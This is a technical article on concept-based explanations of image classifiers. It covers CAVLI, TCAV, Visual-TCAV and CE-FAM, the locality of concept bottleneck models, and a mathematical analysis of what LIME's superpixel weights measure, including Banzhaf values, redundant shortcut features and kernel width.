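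$$S_C(z)=p(z)\,\bigl(1-p(z)\bigr)\,(w\cdot v_C)$$

Here $p(z)$ is the probability of the class on copy $z$, $w$ is the difference between the two classes' weights in the decision layer, and $v_C$ is the CAV. The concept enters the formula only through $w\cdot v_C$, which is the same for every copy. So "snow", "fur" and "indoor" would all produce the same map, apart from scale and sign. A negative $w\cdot v_C$ reverses the sign of both factors in the score, so the score would have the same sign for every concept.

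With many classes, the sensitivity is

$$S_{C,k}(z)=p_k(z)\Bigl(w_k\cdot v_C-\sum_m p_m(z)\,w_m\cdot v_C\Bigr)$$

and the maps for different concepts can differ. They still share the factor $p_k(z)$, which is the class output itself, so some correlation with the decision map comes from the formula and not from where the concept is. Shukla and colleagues do not specify whether they differentiated the raw score or the probability.

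To find where the network detects the concept, an analyst could fit the surrogate to the projection onto the CAV instead:

$$P_C(z)=a(z)\cdot v_C$$

where $a(z)$ is the layer's activations on the copy. A superpixel's weight is then the amount by which showing it moves the activations towards "snow", whatever the class. This target needs no gradients. At the last layer the projection is a weighted sum of deep features, so its map is the same weighted sum of the features' own concept maps. The projection map doesn't show whether the class depends on snow, so the sensitivity and the decision map are still needed for that.

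### Zebras, basketball and smiles

Shukla and colleagues tested CAVLI on two ImageNet classes and three networks, averaging the score over sets of 100 pictures. They compared the averages with TCAV scores, which give the share of a class's pictures with positive sensitivity. The results for "zebra" were as follows, with the Concept Dependency Score first and the TCAV score second:

| Concept | GoogleNet | ResNet | InceptionNet |
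|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.17 / 0.78 | 0.23 / 0.87 | 0.45 / 0.84 |
| Grassland | 0.26 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.71 |
| Indoor | 0.13 / 0.12 | 0.11 / 0.48 | −0.13 / 0.43 |
| Horse | 0.02 / 0.41 | 0.11 / 0.51 | 0.16 / 0.35 |

Their description of these results doesn't match the table. They write that stripes had the highest score for GoogleNet and ResNet, while InceptionNet associated zebras more strongly with grassland. In the table, grassland scores higher than stripes for GoogleNet and ResNet, and stripes score much higher than grassland for InceptionNet. Shukla's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, which presents CAVLI again, repeats both the table and the description. If the table is right, two of the three networks depended more on the background than on the stripes, which would be the kind of shortcut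 CAVLI is supposed to find.

They support the score by arguing that it follows the same trend as TCAV. They don't report a correlation, but it is about 0.68 across the 24 pairs of averages for both classes. Some agreement is inevitable because the new score includes the sensitivity whose sign TCAV counts. The comparison also uses class averages, whereas CAVLI is meant to explain individual decisions. And the two methods disagree on the most interesting comparison, between stripes and grassland, where TCAV ranks stripes higher in all three networks.

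For "basketball", the concepts were ball, jersey, female and race. Shukla and colleagues report higher scores for ball and jersey and a lower one for female. This holds for GoogleNet (0.29, 0.38 and −0.03), but in InceptionNet jersey scored 0.05, the lowest of the four concepts. The race concept, which they trained on pictures of African American faces, scored between 0.18 and 0.24 in the three networks, and they take these scores to confirm earlier evidence that the class is linked to race. The link may be real, but unless the comparison pictures were also faces, the CAV could partly represent faces in general, which appear in many basketball photographs. Repeating the test with a CAV for another group's faces would help to show whether the scores reflect race or the presence of faces.

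The third experiment comes closest to a test with a known answer. Using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they trained a smile classifier on a selection in which smiling went with being female and not smiling with being male. The average scores on test pictures were:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Not smiling | 0.005 | 0.007 |

Smiling women had the highest average, and Shukla and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect the bias they had introduced. The evidence for this is very weak, because the averages have no error bars and the largest gap between them is 0.009. They also didn't train a classifier on balanced data, so it's unclear whether smiling women would have scored highest without the bias. The sensitivity depends on the scale of a layer's activations, so the score has no fixed unit and can't be judged against the zebra scores.

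### When two concepts share a region

In the thesis, Shukla also objects to CAVLI's assumption that a decision depends on a concept if their maps overlap, because overlap is only an association. For example, skin colour and smiling occupy much of the same area of a face, so a smile classifier might get a high score for both concepts when only one of them affects its output.

Elsewhere, the thesis describes hiding superpixels as a counterfactual test, since it shows what the classifier would have predicted without a region. That is fair for the decision map, but hiding a cheek removes skin colour and part of the smile together, so no choice of masks can separate their effects. Separating them requires changing one concept while leaving the other in place.

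One way to do this is to edit the activations instead of the picture. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, start with a CAV averaged over positions, $p_C$, which has one number per channel. At each position of the layer's grid, they measure how far the activations $F_{ab}$ point in that direction, and remove whatever exceeds the average for random pictures:

$$F_{ab}\;\to\;F_{ab}-t\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_{ab}-\bar u)\,p_C,\qquad u_{ab}=\frac{F_{ab}\cdot p_C}{\lVert p_C\rVert^2}$$

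Here $\bar u$ is the average of $u$ over random pictures. The fall in the class score is recorded as $t$ rises from 0 to 1. In principle, this procedure could remove "smiling" from a cheek without changing the skin colour.

They used this test to check their own measure of a concept's importance, which combines location and decision more finely than CAVLI does:

$$a_{C,k}=\sum_{a,b}\hat M_C(a,b)\sum_i \hat p_i\,G_{k,i}(a,b)$$

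The map $\hat M_C$ shows where the network detects the concept, on a scale from 0 to 1. $G_{k,i}(a,b)$ is the contribution of channel $i$ at position $(a,b)$ to class $k$. Integrated Gradients calculates it by adding up gradients as the activations grow from zero to their actual values. The weight $\hat p_i$ is larger the more closely channel $i$ matches the concept. Because of these weights, the dimples and the round shape of a golf ball can get different scores even though they occupy the same pixels.

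De Santis and colleagues applied the measure to a picture of an ox that a network had labelled "dalmatian", and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. They then ran the removal test on 49 pairs of concept and class, with 200 pictures for each pair. Removing a concept with higher importance generally lowered the class score more. The average rank correlation was 1.00 in two ImageNet networks and 0.75 in a third, though a perfect ranking is not hard to get with only about three concepts per class.

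This is better evidence than overlap because it comes from an intervention on the concept, but it still depends on the CAV. If most of the example pictures for "smiling" show people with light skin, the CAV may also partly represent skin colour, and both the importance score and the removal test would then partly reflect skin colour.

### Checking maps against outlined regions

All these methods assume that the map for a concept highlights the right part of the image. The usual check is to compare the map with a region that someone has outlined. A common measure is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area the map and the outline share by the total area they cover together, so a perfect match gives 1. Three groups have run such tests on methods for mapping named concepts, but none included LIME or CAVLI, so the evidence about LIME is indirect.

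The most similar method is one of the Concept Localization Maps that Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues proposed in *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps* (2020). It slides a black patch, 30 pixels wide, across the image in steps of 10 pixels and records how the score of the CAV's own linear classifier changes. That score is the projection onto the CAV plus a constant, so it is the target suggested above in place of sensitivity. Unlike LIME, which hides a random set of superpixels, this method hides one square at a time. The paper also tests two gradient-based versions.

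For the test, they generated 7,500 pictures of large shapes on a black background, with smaller shapes inside them as the concepts. Combinations of the small shapes defined two classes, imitating how a dermatologist combines signs on a skin lesion. The small shapes could overlap, and each had a circular outline for scoring. They kept the top 2% of pixels in each map and compared them with the outline.

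On average, the best patch-based maps covered 68% of the outlined area, against 38% and 36% for the gradient versions. For most concepts that mattered to the classes, coverage was above 80%. The best average IoU was only 26%, so the maps also highlighted a lot of area outside the outlines. The low IoU is partly due to the test itself, since a wide patch can't trace a small shape and a fixed 2% is too large or too small for many shapes.

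The maps were best in SE-ResNeXt-50, the most complex of the three networks, and Lucieri and colleagues conclude that it represented the concepts most accurately. Yet their linear classifiers recognised the concepts least accurately in that network, with an average accuracy of 72.8%, compared with 85.7% in the simplest one. This is hard to explain, since it suggests that a network can give better maps of a concept that is harder to detect from its activations.

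They also made maps for a classifier that sorts CelebA faces into male and female, and judged them by eye because there were no outlines. The "lipstick" maps highlighted lips. The "sideburns" maps highlighted beards in general but never sideburns, and the maps rarely distinguished a goatee from a moustache. Lucieri and colleagues suggest that the network had learned facial hair as a single concept, since telling styles apart wouldn't help it sort faces by gender. The "bald" maps sometimes highlighted hats. This is a good use of concept maps because a sensitivity score alone could not have shown that the CAVs didn't represent the concepts they were named after.

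De Santis and colleagues make their maps without hiding anything. They multiply each channel's grid of activations by the matching number in the averaged CAV, add the results, and set negative values to zero:

$$M_C=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_i p_{C,i}\,F_i\Bigr)$$

This plots the projection onto the CAV at each position, so it shows where the concept is active. That isn't always the part of the image that caused the activation, as Han and colleagues found for vision transformers. De Santis and colleagues give the same reason for restricting their method to convolutional networks, where each position mostly reflects the pixels near it.

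The maps were tested on a network trained to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras in pictures that all carried a coloured square with the letter C, T or Z. The squares had been placed by computer, so their exact positions were known. The average overlap between the maps and the squares, measured with a version of IoU that accepts graded maps, was 0.43 for C, 0.45 for T and zero for Z.

The zero is correct because this network had never learned the Z and labelled any picture without a C or T as a zebra. The map for a concept that the network doesn't represent should be blank, even with a large purple Z in the picture, but comparing maps with outlines would count the blank map as a failure. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (2024) proposes a similar measure, the share of a map's positive weight that falls inside the outline, and states that this measure assumes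 the model uses the information inside the outline to detect the concept.

The same experiment points to a problem with how LIME displays its results. De Santis and colleagues normally scale each map using example pictures with and without the concept, so a picture without the letter gives a nearly blank map. When they instead scaled each map by its own highest and lowest values, the average activation on pictures without the letter rose from 0.003 to 0.44 for C, and from 0.001 to 0.27 for T. LIME's usual display similarly highlights the superpixels with the largest positive weights, however small those weights are, so a concept map for "fence" will usually highlight something even in a picture with no fence. Running the same CAV on pictures known to lack the concept would show how large a weight must be to count as evidence of the concept.

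They also asked GPT-5 to judge, from an explanation, whether the object or the letter had mattered more to a classifier. It was right 98% of the time with Visual-TCAV, 72% with Grad-CAM and 66% with Integrated Gradients. The comparison was uneven because, with Visual-TCAV, GPT-5 received a separate map and a numerical importance for each of the two candidates and could pick the larger number. With the other methods, it received one unlabelled heatmap. The result supports giving people named concepts with numbers attached, but it isn't evidence that Visual-TCAV's maps were better placed.

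### Maps for any concept that has a name

Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, ran the largest of these tests. Their method needs no example pictures of the concept. They attach a small extra network to the classifier and train it to reproduce the output of CLIP, a model that, like SigLIP, scores how well a text fits a picture. An analyst can then type "feather" and get a concept score from the classifier's activations. The gradients of that score determine how much each channel contributes to the map, as the gradients of a class score do in Grad-CAM.

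They used Broden, a collection of 63,305 pictures with outlines for objects, parts, colours and materials. Instead of choosing one cut-off for each map, they calculated the IoU at many cut-offs and took the area under the resulting curve. Large regions score well on this measure even by chance, so they rescaled it:

$$\mathrm{NRA}=\frac{A-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}}-A_{\text{random}}}$$

$A$ is the area for the map, and the other two terms are the areas for a random map and a perfect one. They counted a concept as a hit if this came to more than 0.5. For a ResNet-50, the hit rates were:

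| Method | Objects | Parts | Colours | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE-FAM | 0.299 | 0.110 | 0.044 | 0.145 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.147 | 0.050 | 0.154 | 0.070 |
| WWW | 0.110 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.032 |

The earlier methods CLIP-Dissect and WWW match each concept to single channels. Combining channels worked better for everything except colours, where Kuroki and Yamasaki suspect that a few channels are enough and the rest add noise. But even the best method located only three in ten objects and one in nine parts. Taking the best of four candidate maps for each concept raised CE-FAM's average hit rate from 0.149 to 0.247, but Kuroki and Yamasaki chose the best map using the outlines, which an analyst wouldn't have for a new picture.

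The method did much better when the concept was the main object in the picture. Its hit rate was 0.744 on ImageNet-S, which has outlines for the ImageNet classes. Main objects are the easiest concepts to map but the least useful for finding shortcuts, which tend to involve backgrounds, small objects and details nobody thought to label.

Maps can still be useful when hit rates are low, because an analyst can test a particular map by altering the image. When the ResNet-50 labelled an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch, CE-FAM gave "yellow" a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting". Kuroki and Yamasaki hid the regions CE-FAM had marked as yellow, and the classifier then identified the bird correctly. This result supports the explanation for this picture much more strongly than the hit rate for colours would suggest, but they report only one case.

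### Concept detectors that respond to something else

A map can also miss the outlined region because the concept detector actually responds to other pixels. The clearest evidence comes from concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named concepts and then choose the label from those predictions alone. These models are appealing because anyone can read the concepts behind a decision, but this only works if a prediction such as "grey tail" depends on the tail.

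Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested this by covering parts of pictures with black. For each concept, they covered either the part it refers to or the region of an unrelated concept, and measured how much the prediction changed on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Pictures | Covering the relevant part | Covering an unrelated part |
|---|---|---|
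| Simple shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes (COCO) | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.113 | 0.107 |

On the bird pictures, it made almost no difference which part was covered. The model could still predict a tail's colour when the tail was covered, because in this dataset the colour can be inferred from the body and head. Filling the covered area with an average colour instead of black led to the same conclusion. A more recent type of model, which gets its concept labels from CLIP instead of from people, was no better on birds, with changes of 0.053 and 0.052.

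A simple bound shows why ordinary training allows this. Suppose that $s$ other concepts each predict the one of interest with an error of at most $\alpha$, and that each of these cues is present with probability at least $\beta$. Raman and colleagues prove that some predictor can ignore the concept's own pixels entirely and still have an error of at most

$$\epsilon\le\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

The second term is the chance that none of the cues is present, assuming they occur independently. With five cues that are each present half the time and wrong at most 5% of the time, the bound is about 8%. Training that rewards only correct concept labels therefore does little to favor the tail over such a set of cues. The remedy is to train on pictures with more varied combinations of concepts, which makes the cues less reliable. In the experiments, including half of the available combinations was enough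 to remove much of the problem.

In the simple-shapes images, Raman and colleagues placed a triangle or a square at each location independently, so no shape carried any information about another. Covering the relevant shape had a large effect on the concept prediction and covering the others had a small one, as it should. But when they searched for the most damaging changes outside the relevant region, they could shift the concept predictions by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks. LIME's masks resemble the covering test, so a LIME map would have looked correct here. This is probably acceptable for finding shortcuts, since ordinary photographs don't contain changes designed to fool the network, but a clean map doesn't guarantee that the detector ignores the rest of the picture.

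Other researchers have found similar problems with maps from concept bottleneck models. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the map for "grey leg" covered a nuthatch's whole body, and the map for "blue crown" highlighted a region around the leg. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared several models that get their concepts from CLIP-like systems, and found that being better at choosing the right concepts did not always mean being better at locating them. One model, which had used boxes from an object detector during training, mostly based its decisions on concepts that were in the picture, but located them relatively poorly. Another located concepts better but relied more often on ones that weren't there.

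The same thing can happen with a CAV, because it also comes from a classifier trained on labelled examples. If the example pictures for "striped" mostly show animals on grassland, the CAV may respond partly to grass. TCAV scores would then indicate that the zebra class depends on stripes, and CAVLI's two maps might overlap on the grass, which would seem to confirm that result.

Jeon and colleagues black out the box around a part and measure how far the concept's score falls. This direct check would also work here, but fitting LIME to the projection onto the CAV is more thorough, because it hides many combinations of regions and needs no box. If the grass gets as much weight as the zebra, the analyst should collect better examples of stripes before drawing any conclusion about the classifier.

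## What theory says the weights measure

Comparing the weights of the grass and the zebra is useful only if a larger weight means a larger influence on the target. It often does, but a background can control a classifier's output almost completely even when every superpixel in it has a weight close to zero. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what LIME's weights converge to, which makes it possible to calculate when this happens.

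### The limit of the weights

Their analysis follows LIME's default code with two simplifications. They assume that the target is bounded, meaning that its size never exceeds some number $M$, and they leave out the ridge penalty, so the surrogate is an ordinary weighted least-squares fit. The weights then settle around fixed values as the number of copies $n$ grows. To get within $\varepsilon$ of those values with probability at least $1-\eta$, it is enough to have, up to a constant factor,

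$$n \gtrsim \max(M,M^2)\,\varepsilon^{-2}\,d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}\log\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

where $d$ is the number of superpixels and $\nu$ is the width of the kernel, the function that gives more weight to copies closer to the original. The default width is 0.25. For a picture with 60 superpixels and a target between 0 and 1, the full bound asks for about $10^{49}$ copies to get within 0.1 with 95% confidence. So it proves that there is a limit but is no help in choosing the number of copies. In tests on simple functions, 1,000 copies already gave weights close to the predicted ones.

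The theorem doesn't cover the Lasso step that Ribeiro and colleagues used to select superpixels. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that LIME gives no guarantee about which superpixels that step keeps.

The limiting weight of superpixel $j$ is

$$w_j=\frac{1}{c_d}\Bigl(\sigma_1\,\mathbb{E}[\pi f(z)]+\sigma_2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi z'_j f(z)]+\sigma_3\sum_{k\ne j}\mathbb{E}[\pi z'_k f(z)]\Bigr)$$

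where $\pi$ is the kernel weight of a copy and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random masks. The constants depend only on the number of superpixels and the kernel. With $\alpha_p=\mathbb{E}[\pi z'_1\cdots z'_p]$ and $\delta=\alpha_1-\alpha_2$, they are

$$c_d=\alpha_0\bigl(\alpha_1+(d-1)\alpha_2\bigr)-d\,\alpha_1^2,\qquad \sigma_1=-\alpha_1$$

$$\sigma_3=\frac{\alpha_1^2-\alpha_0\alpha_2}{\delta},\qquad \sigma_2=\sigma_3+\frac{c_d}{\delta}$$

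All this becomes much simpler when the kernel is so wide that every copy counts equally. The ratio $\sigma_3/c_d$ then vanishes, while $\sigma_2/c_d$ approaches 4 and $\sigma_1/c_d$ approaches −2, which leaves

$$w_j=2\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f\mid z'_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[f]\bigr)=\mathbb{E}[f\mid z'_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[f\mid z'_j=0]$$

A superpixel's weight is the average target when it is visible minus the average when it is hidden, where each of the other superpixels is hidden with probability 1/2. The weight therefore measures the region's effect in images that are about half hidden, which may differ from its effect in the original photograph.

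This quantity is much older than LIME. It is the Banzhaf value from voting theory, which measures how much one voter's support changes the outcome, averaged over all the ways the others could vote. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) credits Hammer and Holzman with showing that an unweighted least-squares fit gives exactly these values. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) connects such results to LIME by treating superpixels as the voters and the target as the outcome. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) uses this connection to estimate Banzhaf values quickly by fitting a regression.

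### Shapes, linear functions and the fill

Garreau and Mardaoui applied their formula to functions for which the right explanation is obvious. One is a shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. With black fill, if the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, LIME correctly gives that superpixel a weight of 1 and all the others 0.

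If the shape spans $p$ superpixels, each gets the same weight. The paper gives this weight as about $1/2^p$ for a wide kernel, but its own formula yields $1/2^{p-1}$, the value Garreau and Mardaoui use in slides from 2022.

The other function is linear, a sum of pixel values $x_u$ with coefficients $\lambda_u$. For the set $J_j$ of pixels in superpixel $j$, the weight is

$$w_j=\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u\,(x_u-\bar x_u)$$

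where $\bar x_u$ is the value of the fill at pixel $u$. The kernel width drops out completely. With black fill, $\bar x_u$ is zero, and the weight is simply what the superpixel contributes to the sum.

With LIME's default mean-colour fill, the same formula gives a superpixel a weight of exactly zero if the function responds to brightness, so that $\lambda_u$ is the same throughout the superpixel. The differences from the mean add up to zero, no matter how much the function depends on the superpixel. The shape detector has a similar problem, because a bright superpixel may still pass the threshold after LIME replaces it with its mean colour.

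Smooth snow is close to the worst case for mean-colour fill, since its mean colour looks a lot like snow. In the slides, the first problem Garreau and Mardaoui list with LIME is that it can't detect that a superpixel matters if the superpixel resembles its fill. Black fill solves this problem for snow but causes it for dark regions, so it makes sense to run LIME with both fills.

### Which results apply to features and concepts

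The limit theorem and the explicit formula hold for any target, because a picture with $d$ superpixels has only $2^d$ possible perturbed copies. A feature's activation, the conceptual sensitivity and the projection onto a CAV are therefore all bounded on these copies. The weights are also linear in the target, so a decision map for the raw class score is a weighted sum of concept maps.

The shape result doesn't depend on pixels either, and holds for any target that switches on exactly when a certain group of superpixels is visible. The formula for linear functions doesn't cover deep features, which aren't linear in the pixels. But the map is still accurate under a weaker condition, that the target is a sum of separate contributions, one from each superpixel. Each weight then equals its superpixel's contribution, whatever the kernel.

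In a ResNet-50, a deep feature is the average of a grid of activations, so it may be closer to a sum of contributions from separate image regions than a class probability is, because the probability levels off near 1. This is a reason to use raw scores and features as targets instead of probabilities. Even a feature is never exactly such a sum, though, because each position in the grid responds to a large part of the image.

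For more complicated models, Garreau and Mardaoui tried replacing the model with a linear approximation. They averaged its gradient along a straight path from the picture to the fill and used the averages as the coefficients:

$$w_j\approx\sum_{u\in J_j}(x_u-\bar x_u)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl((1-t)x+t\bar x\bigr)}{\partial x_u}\,dt$$

Summing Integrated Gradients over a superpixel gives a score that can be compared with its LIME weight. One experiment compared the five highest-scoring superpixels under each method on 1,000 pictures per dataset. It used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of superpixels on both lists by the number on at least one. On small CIFAR-10 pictures, the index fell from 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer to 0.71 for a 12-layer network. For three large networks on ordinary photographs, it was 0.35 to 0.43, compared with about 0.05 by chance. An index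 of 0.43 means that the two lists share three of their five superpixels. On these large networks, the methods agree more than chance would explain, but not closely enough for one to replace the other.

This approximation needs a smooth target. A random forest's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and its Integrated Gradients are zero even where LIME's weights are large. CAVLI's target, the conceptual sensitivity, can have the same problem. In a network built from linear operations and ReLUs, the raw class score is piecewise linear in the activations, so the conceptual sensitivity is piecewise constant and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. LIME can still map it, but the map can't be checked against Integrated Gradients.

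### Two patches of snow

A shape detector responds only to the whole shape, whereas a classifier that uses snow may respond to any part of it. Suppose a photograph contains two patches of snow, each covering one superpixel. An AND feature equals 1 only if both patches are visible, and an OR feature equals 1 if at least one is. LIME makes copies of the photograph in which each superpixel is visible with probability one half, and it weights all copies equally.

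The AND feature is on half the time when the left patch is visible and never when it is hidden, so the patch's weight is 1/2 − 0 = 1/2. The OR feature is always on when the left patch is visible and on half the time when it is hidden, so the patch's weight is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The right patch gets the same weights by symmetry, and any other superpixel gets zero, so the two features have identical maps.

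The surrogates differ only in their constant terms, which are −0.25 for AND and 0.25 for OR:

| Left patch | Right patch | AND | Surrogate for AND | OR | Surrogate for OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| visible | hidden | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| hidden | visible | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| visible | visible | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |

Both surrogates are wrong by 0.25 on every copy, so their mean squared error is 1/16. Each feature has a variance of 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, so R squared is 1 − (1/16)/(3/16) = 2/3 for both.

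Yet hiding the left patch in the actual photograph turns the AND feature off and has no effect on the OR feature. The constant term would distinguish the two, but LIME's map doesn't display it. An easier check is to hide each highlighted region on its own and measure the change in the target.

### Shortcuts spread over many patches

With $m$ patches, an AND feature is on with probability $2^{-(m-1)}$ when a given patch is visible and never when it is hidden. An OR feature is always on when the patch is visible, and on with probability $1-2^{-(m-1)}$ when it is hidden. Both differences are the same:

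$$w=2^{-(m-1)}$$

R squared follows from a result of Marichal and Mathonet, who show that it is the sum of the squared correlations between the target and each superpixel. Every patch accounts for a variance of $w^2/4=2^{-2m}$, and the feature's total variance is $2^{-m}(1-2^{-m})$, so

$$R^2=\frac{m\,2^{-2m}}{2^{-m}(1-2^{-m})}=\frac{m}{2^m-1}$$

For six patches, each weight is 1/32, or about 0.03, and R squared is about 0.10. Other rules for combining the six patches give very different results, even though hiding all of them lowers the feature from 1 to 0 in every case:

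| The feature | Weight of each patch | R squared | Drop from hiding one patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| needs all six | 0.03 | 0.10 | 1 |
| needs any one | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0 |
| needs at least three | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0 |
| adds them up evenly | 0.17 | 1 | 0.17 |

So LIME can find a shortcut spread over a background if the classifier needs a fair amount of that background or adds up evidence from across it. Finding the shortcut is difficult when any small part of the background is enough for the classifier.

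In an invented example, a husky classifier's score is 0.9 if any of six snow patches is visible, plus 0.1 if the dog's ear is visible. Because LIME's weights are linear in the score, each snow patch gets 0.9/32, or about 0.03, and the ear gets 0.1. LIME would rank the ear first, suggesting that the classifier relies on the dog, although hiding all the snow would lower the score from 1.0 to 0.1. A low R squared can indicate that the linear model fits poorly in such cases, but it doesn't identify the cause.

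Real backgrounds usually have more than six superpixels. Quickshift produced about 60 per photograph in Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments, so a background that fills half the picture might have 30, and each would have a limiting weight of about two billionths. Even with ten background superpixels, a random mask hides all of them in only one of every 1,024 copies on average. There is a 38% chance that this never happens in 1,000 copies. An OR feature then has the same value on every copy, and its map is blank.

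### Closeness weighting and coarser segments

Giving closer copies more weight pushes the AND and OR features in opposite directions. The calculation is easy for a kernel that multiplies a copy's weight by the same factor for every hidden superpixel, because this has the same effect as showing each superpixel independently with some probability $p$ above one half. Marichal and Mathonet give a general formula for this case, and for $m$ patches it yields

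$$w_{\text{AND}}=p^{\,m-1}\qquad\qquad w_{\text{OR}}=(1-p)^{m-1}$$

| Probability of showing a superpixel | AND, two patches | OR, two patches | AND, six patches | OR, six patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.00001 |

As $p$ approaches 1, the weight becomes the effect of hiding that superpixel alone, which is 1 for AND and 0 for OR. Making an explanation more local therefore makes it better at distinguishing the two features but worse at detecting a shortcut such as snow when any single patch is enough to trigger it. An analyst who suspects such a shortcut should hide more of the picture, for example by showing each superpixel with probability 0.3, even though the copies will look less like photographs.

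LIME's default kernel gives nearly the same results as no weighting. In a picture with 60 superpixels and about half of them hidden, hiding one more lowers a copy's weight by about 5%. The weighting is roughly equivalent to setting $p=0.51$.

A weight can change sign when the kernel changes. For example, a feature that is on when exactly one of two patches is visible gives each patch a weight of $1-2p$, which is positive when $p < 1/2$ and negative when $p > 1/2$. The slides by Garreau and Mardaoui show a superpixel whose weight for InceptionV3 changed sign as they varied the kernel width.

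*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that three methods correspond to LIME with particular kernels: hiding one feature at a time, Banzhaf values and Shapley values. Shapley values, which KernelSHAP estimates, divide the whole difference in the classifier's output between the full image and the fully hidden one among the superpixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that LIME's own kernel doesn't satisfy the conditions that define Shapley values. With Shapley values, each of the six patches gets 1/6 for both AND and OR. In the husky example, each snow patch would get 0.15 and outrank the ear. With 30 snow patches, each would get only 0.03, but their weights would still total 0.9, so an analyst who added them up would find the shortcut.

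The same addition doesn't work for LIME. The six weights of an OR feature add up to only 0.19, although hiding all the snow lowers the feature by 1. To measure the effect of the whole background, an analyst therefore has to merge its patches into one segment and run LIME again. Covert and colleagues explain that when two superpixels are merged, the Banzhaf value of the new one is the sum of the old two. Merging also changes the weights of the other patches, because fewer separate pieces can now replace each other. For the OR feature, the weight of each segment rises from 0.03 with six pieces to 0.06 with five, 0.125 with four, 0.25 with three, 0.5 with two and 1 with one.

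The theory allows segments made of separate areas, such as the snow on both sides of a dog. The disadvantage is that a large segment may mix several things, such as a fence and the grass in front of it.

### What a narrow kernel does

The default width of 0.25 is wide only because the code measures the cosine distance between masks, which never exceeds 1. With Euclidean distance, the squared distance is the number of hidden superpixels, and the same width has drastic effects. Ribeiro and colleagues recommended cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images, according to SLDS LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood*, but *LIMEtree* (2020) reports that cosine distance gave more intelligible explanations for images.

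Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, analyse this version. For a copy with $h$ hidden superpixels, they use the weight

$$\pi=e^{-h/\sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma=0.25$, a copy with one superpixel hidden has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and a copy with ten of 20 hidden has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Only about two random masks in 100,000 hide fewer than two of the 20 superpixels, so a run with 1,000 copies will usually contain no such mask.

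The ridge penalty stays at its default strength of $\lambda=1$. If the errors have almost no weight in the fit, the penalty pushes all the surrogate weights close to zero. Garreau and Mardaoui could ignore the penalty because, with cosine distance, most copies have a weight of around 0.5.

The tiny weights that remain are also close to arbitrary. When the penalty dominates, the solution in Tan and colleagues' formulation, which has no constant term, is approximately

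$$\hat w\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i \pi_i\,f(z_i)\,z'_i$$

Each additional hidden superpixel divides a copy's weight by about nine million, so the few copies with the fewest hidden superpixels determine the whole ranking. A different random seed produces a different set of these copies and therefore a different map. In tests on ImageNet, the top 20 superpixels from different runs had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 copies. Removing the kernel made the maps more stable. Removing the penalty helped less, because almost no copies then have enough weight to determine the solution.

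Their remedy, GLIME-Binomial, builds the kernel into the choice of masks. It shows each superpixel with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

and gives every copy a weight of 1. Close copies now come up often instead of counting for more, so the limit is the same, but no copy goes to waste. Tan and colleagues prove that a number of copies proportional to $d^5e^{4/\sigma^2}$ is enough for this version, compared with $d^9\,2^{8d}e^{8/\sigma^2}$ for LIME. (The proof in their appendix gives a smaller figure for LIME, $d^5\,2^{4d}e^{4/\sigma^2}$.) They conclude that their version converges exponentially faster. Both figures are numbers of copies that suffice, not numbers that are necessary, so they don't prove this by themselves. The experiments support it better, since 200 to 400 copies were enough for stable maps.

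That stability means less at the narrowest setting, $\sigma=0.25$, where the formula hides a given superpixel about once in nine million draws and practically every copy is the original picture. Repeated runs will agree, but they can't show which regions matter. The results fit this explanation: with 1,024 copies, the Jaccard index was 0.998 at $\sigma=0.25$ and fell to 0.661 at $\sigma=5$, where $p$ is close to one half and the copies differ. The documentation of Xplique, an explanation library from DEEL, warns that the width must be adapted to the size of the inputs, because otherwise all the similarities are close to zero.

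Faster convergence doesn't help when the snow patches are redundant either, because the weights converge to the same limit. At $\sigma=1$, $p$ is 0.73, and each of six interchangeable patches gets a weight of about 0.001.

Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the picture instead of hiding parts of it, so it needs no fill. But its weights then describe how the target responds to small changes. If a classifier already gives "husky" a probability near 1 because of the snow, a little noise may hardly change that probability.

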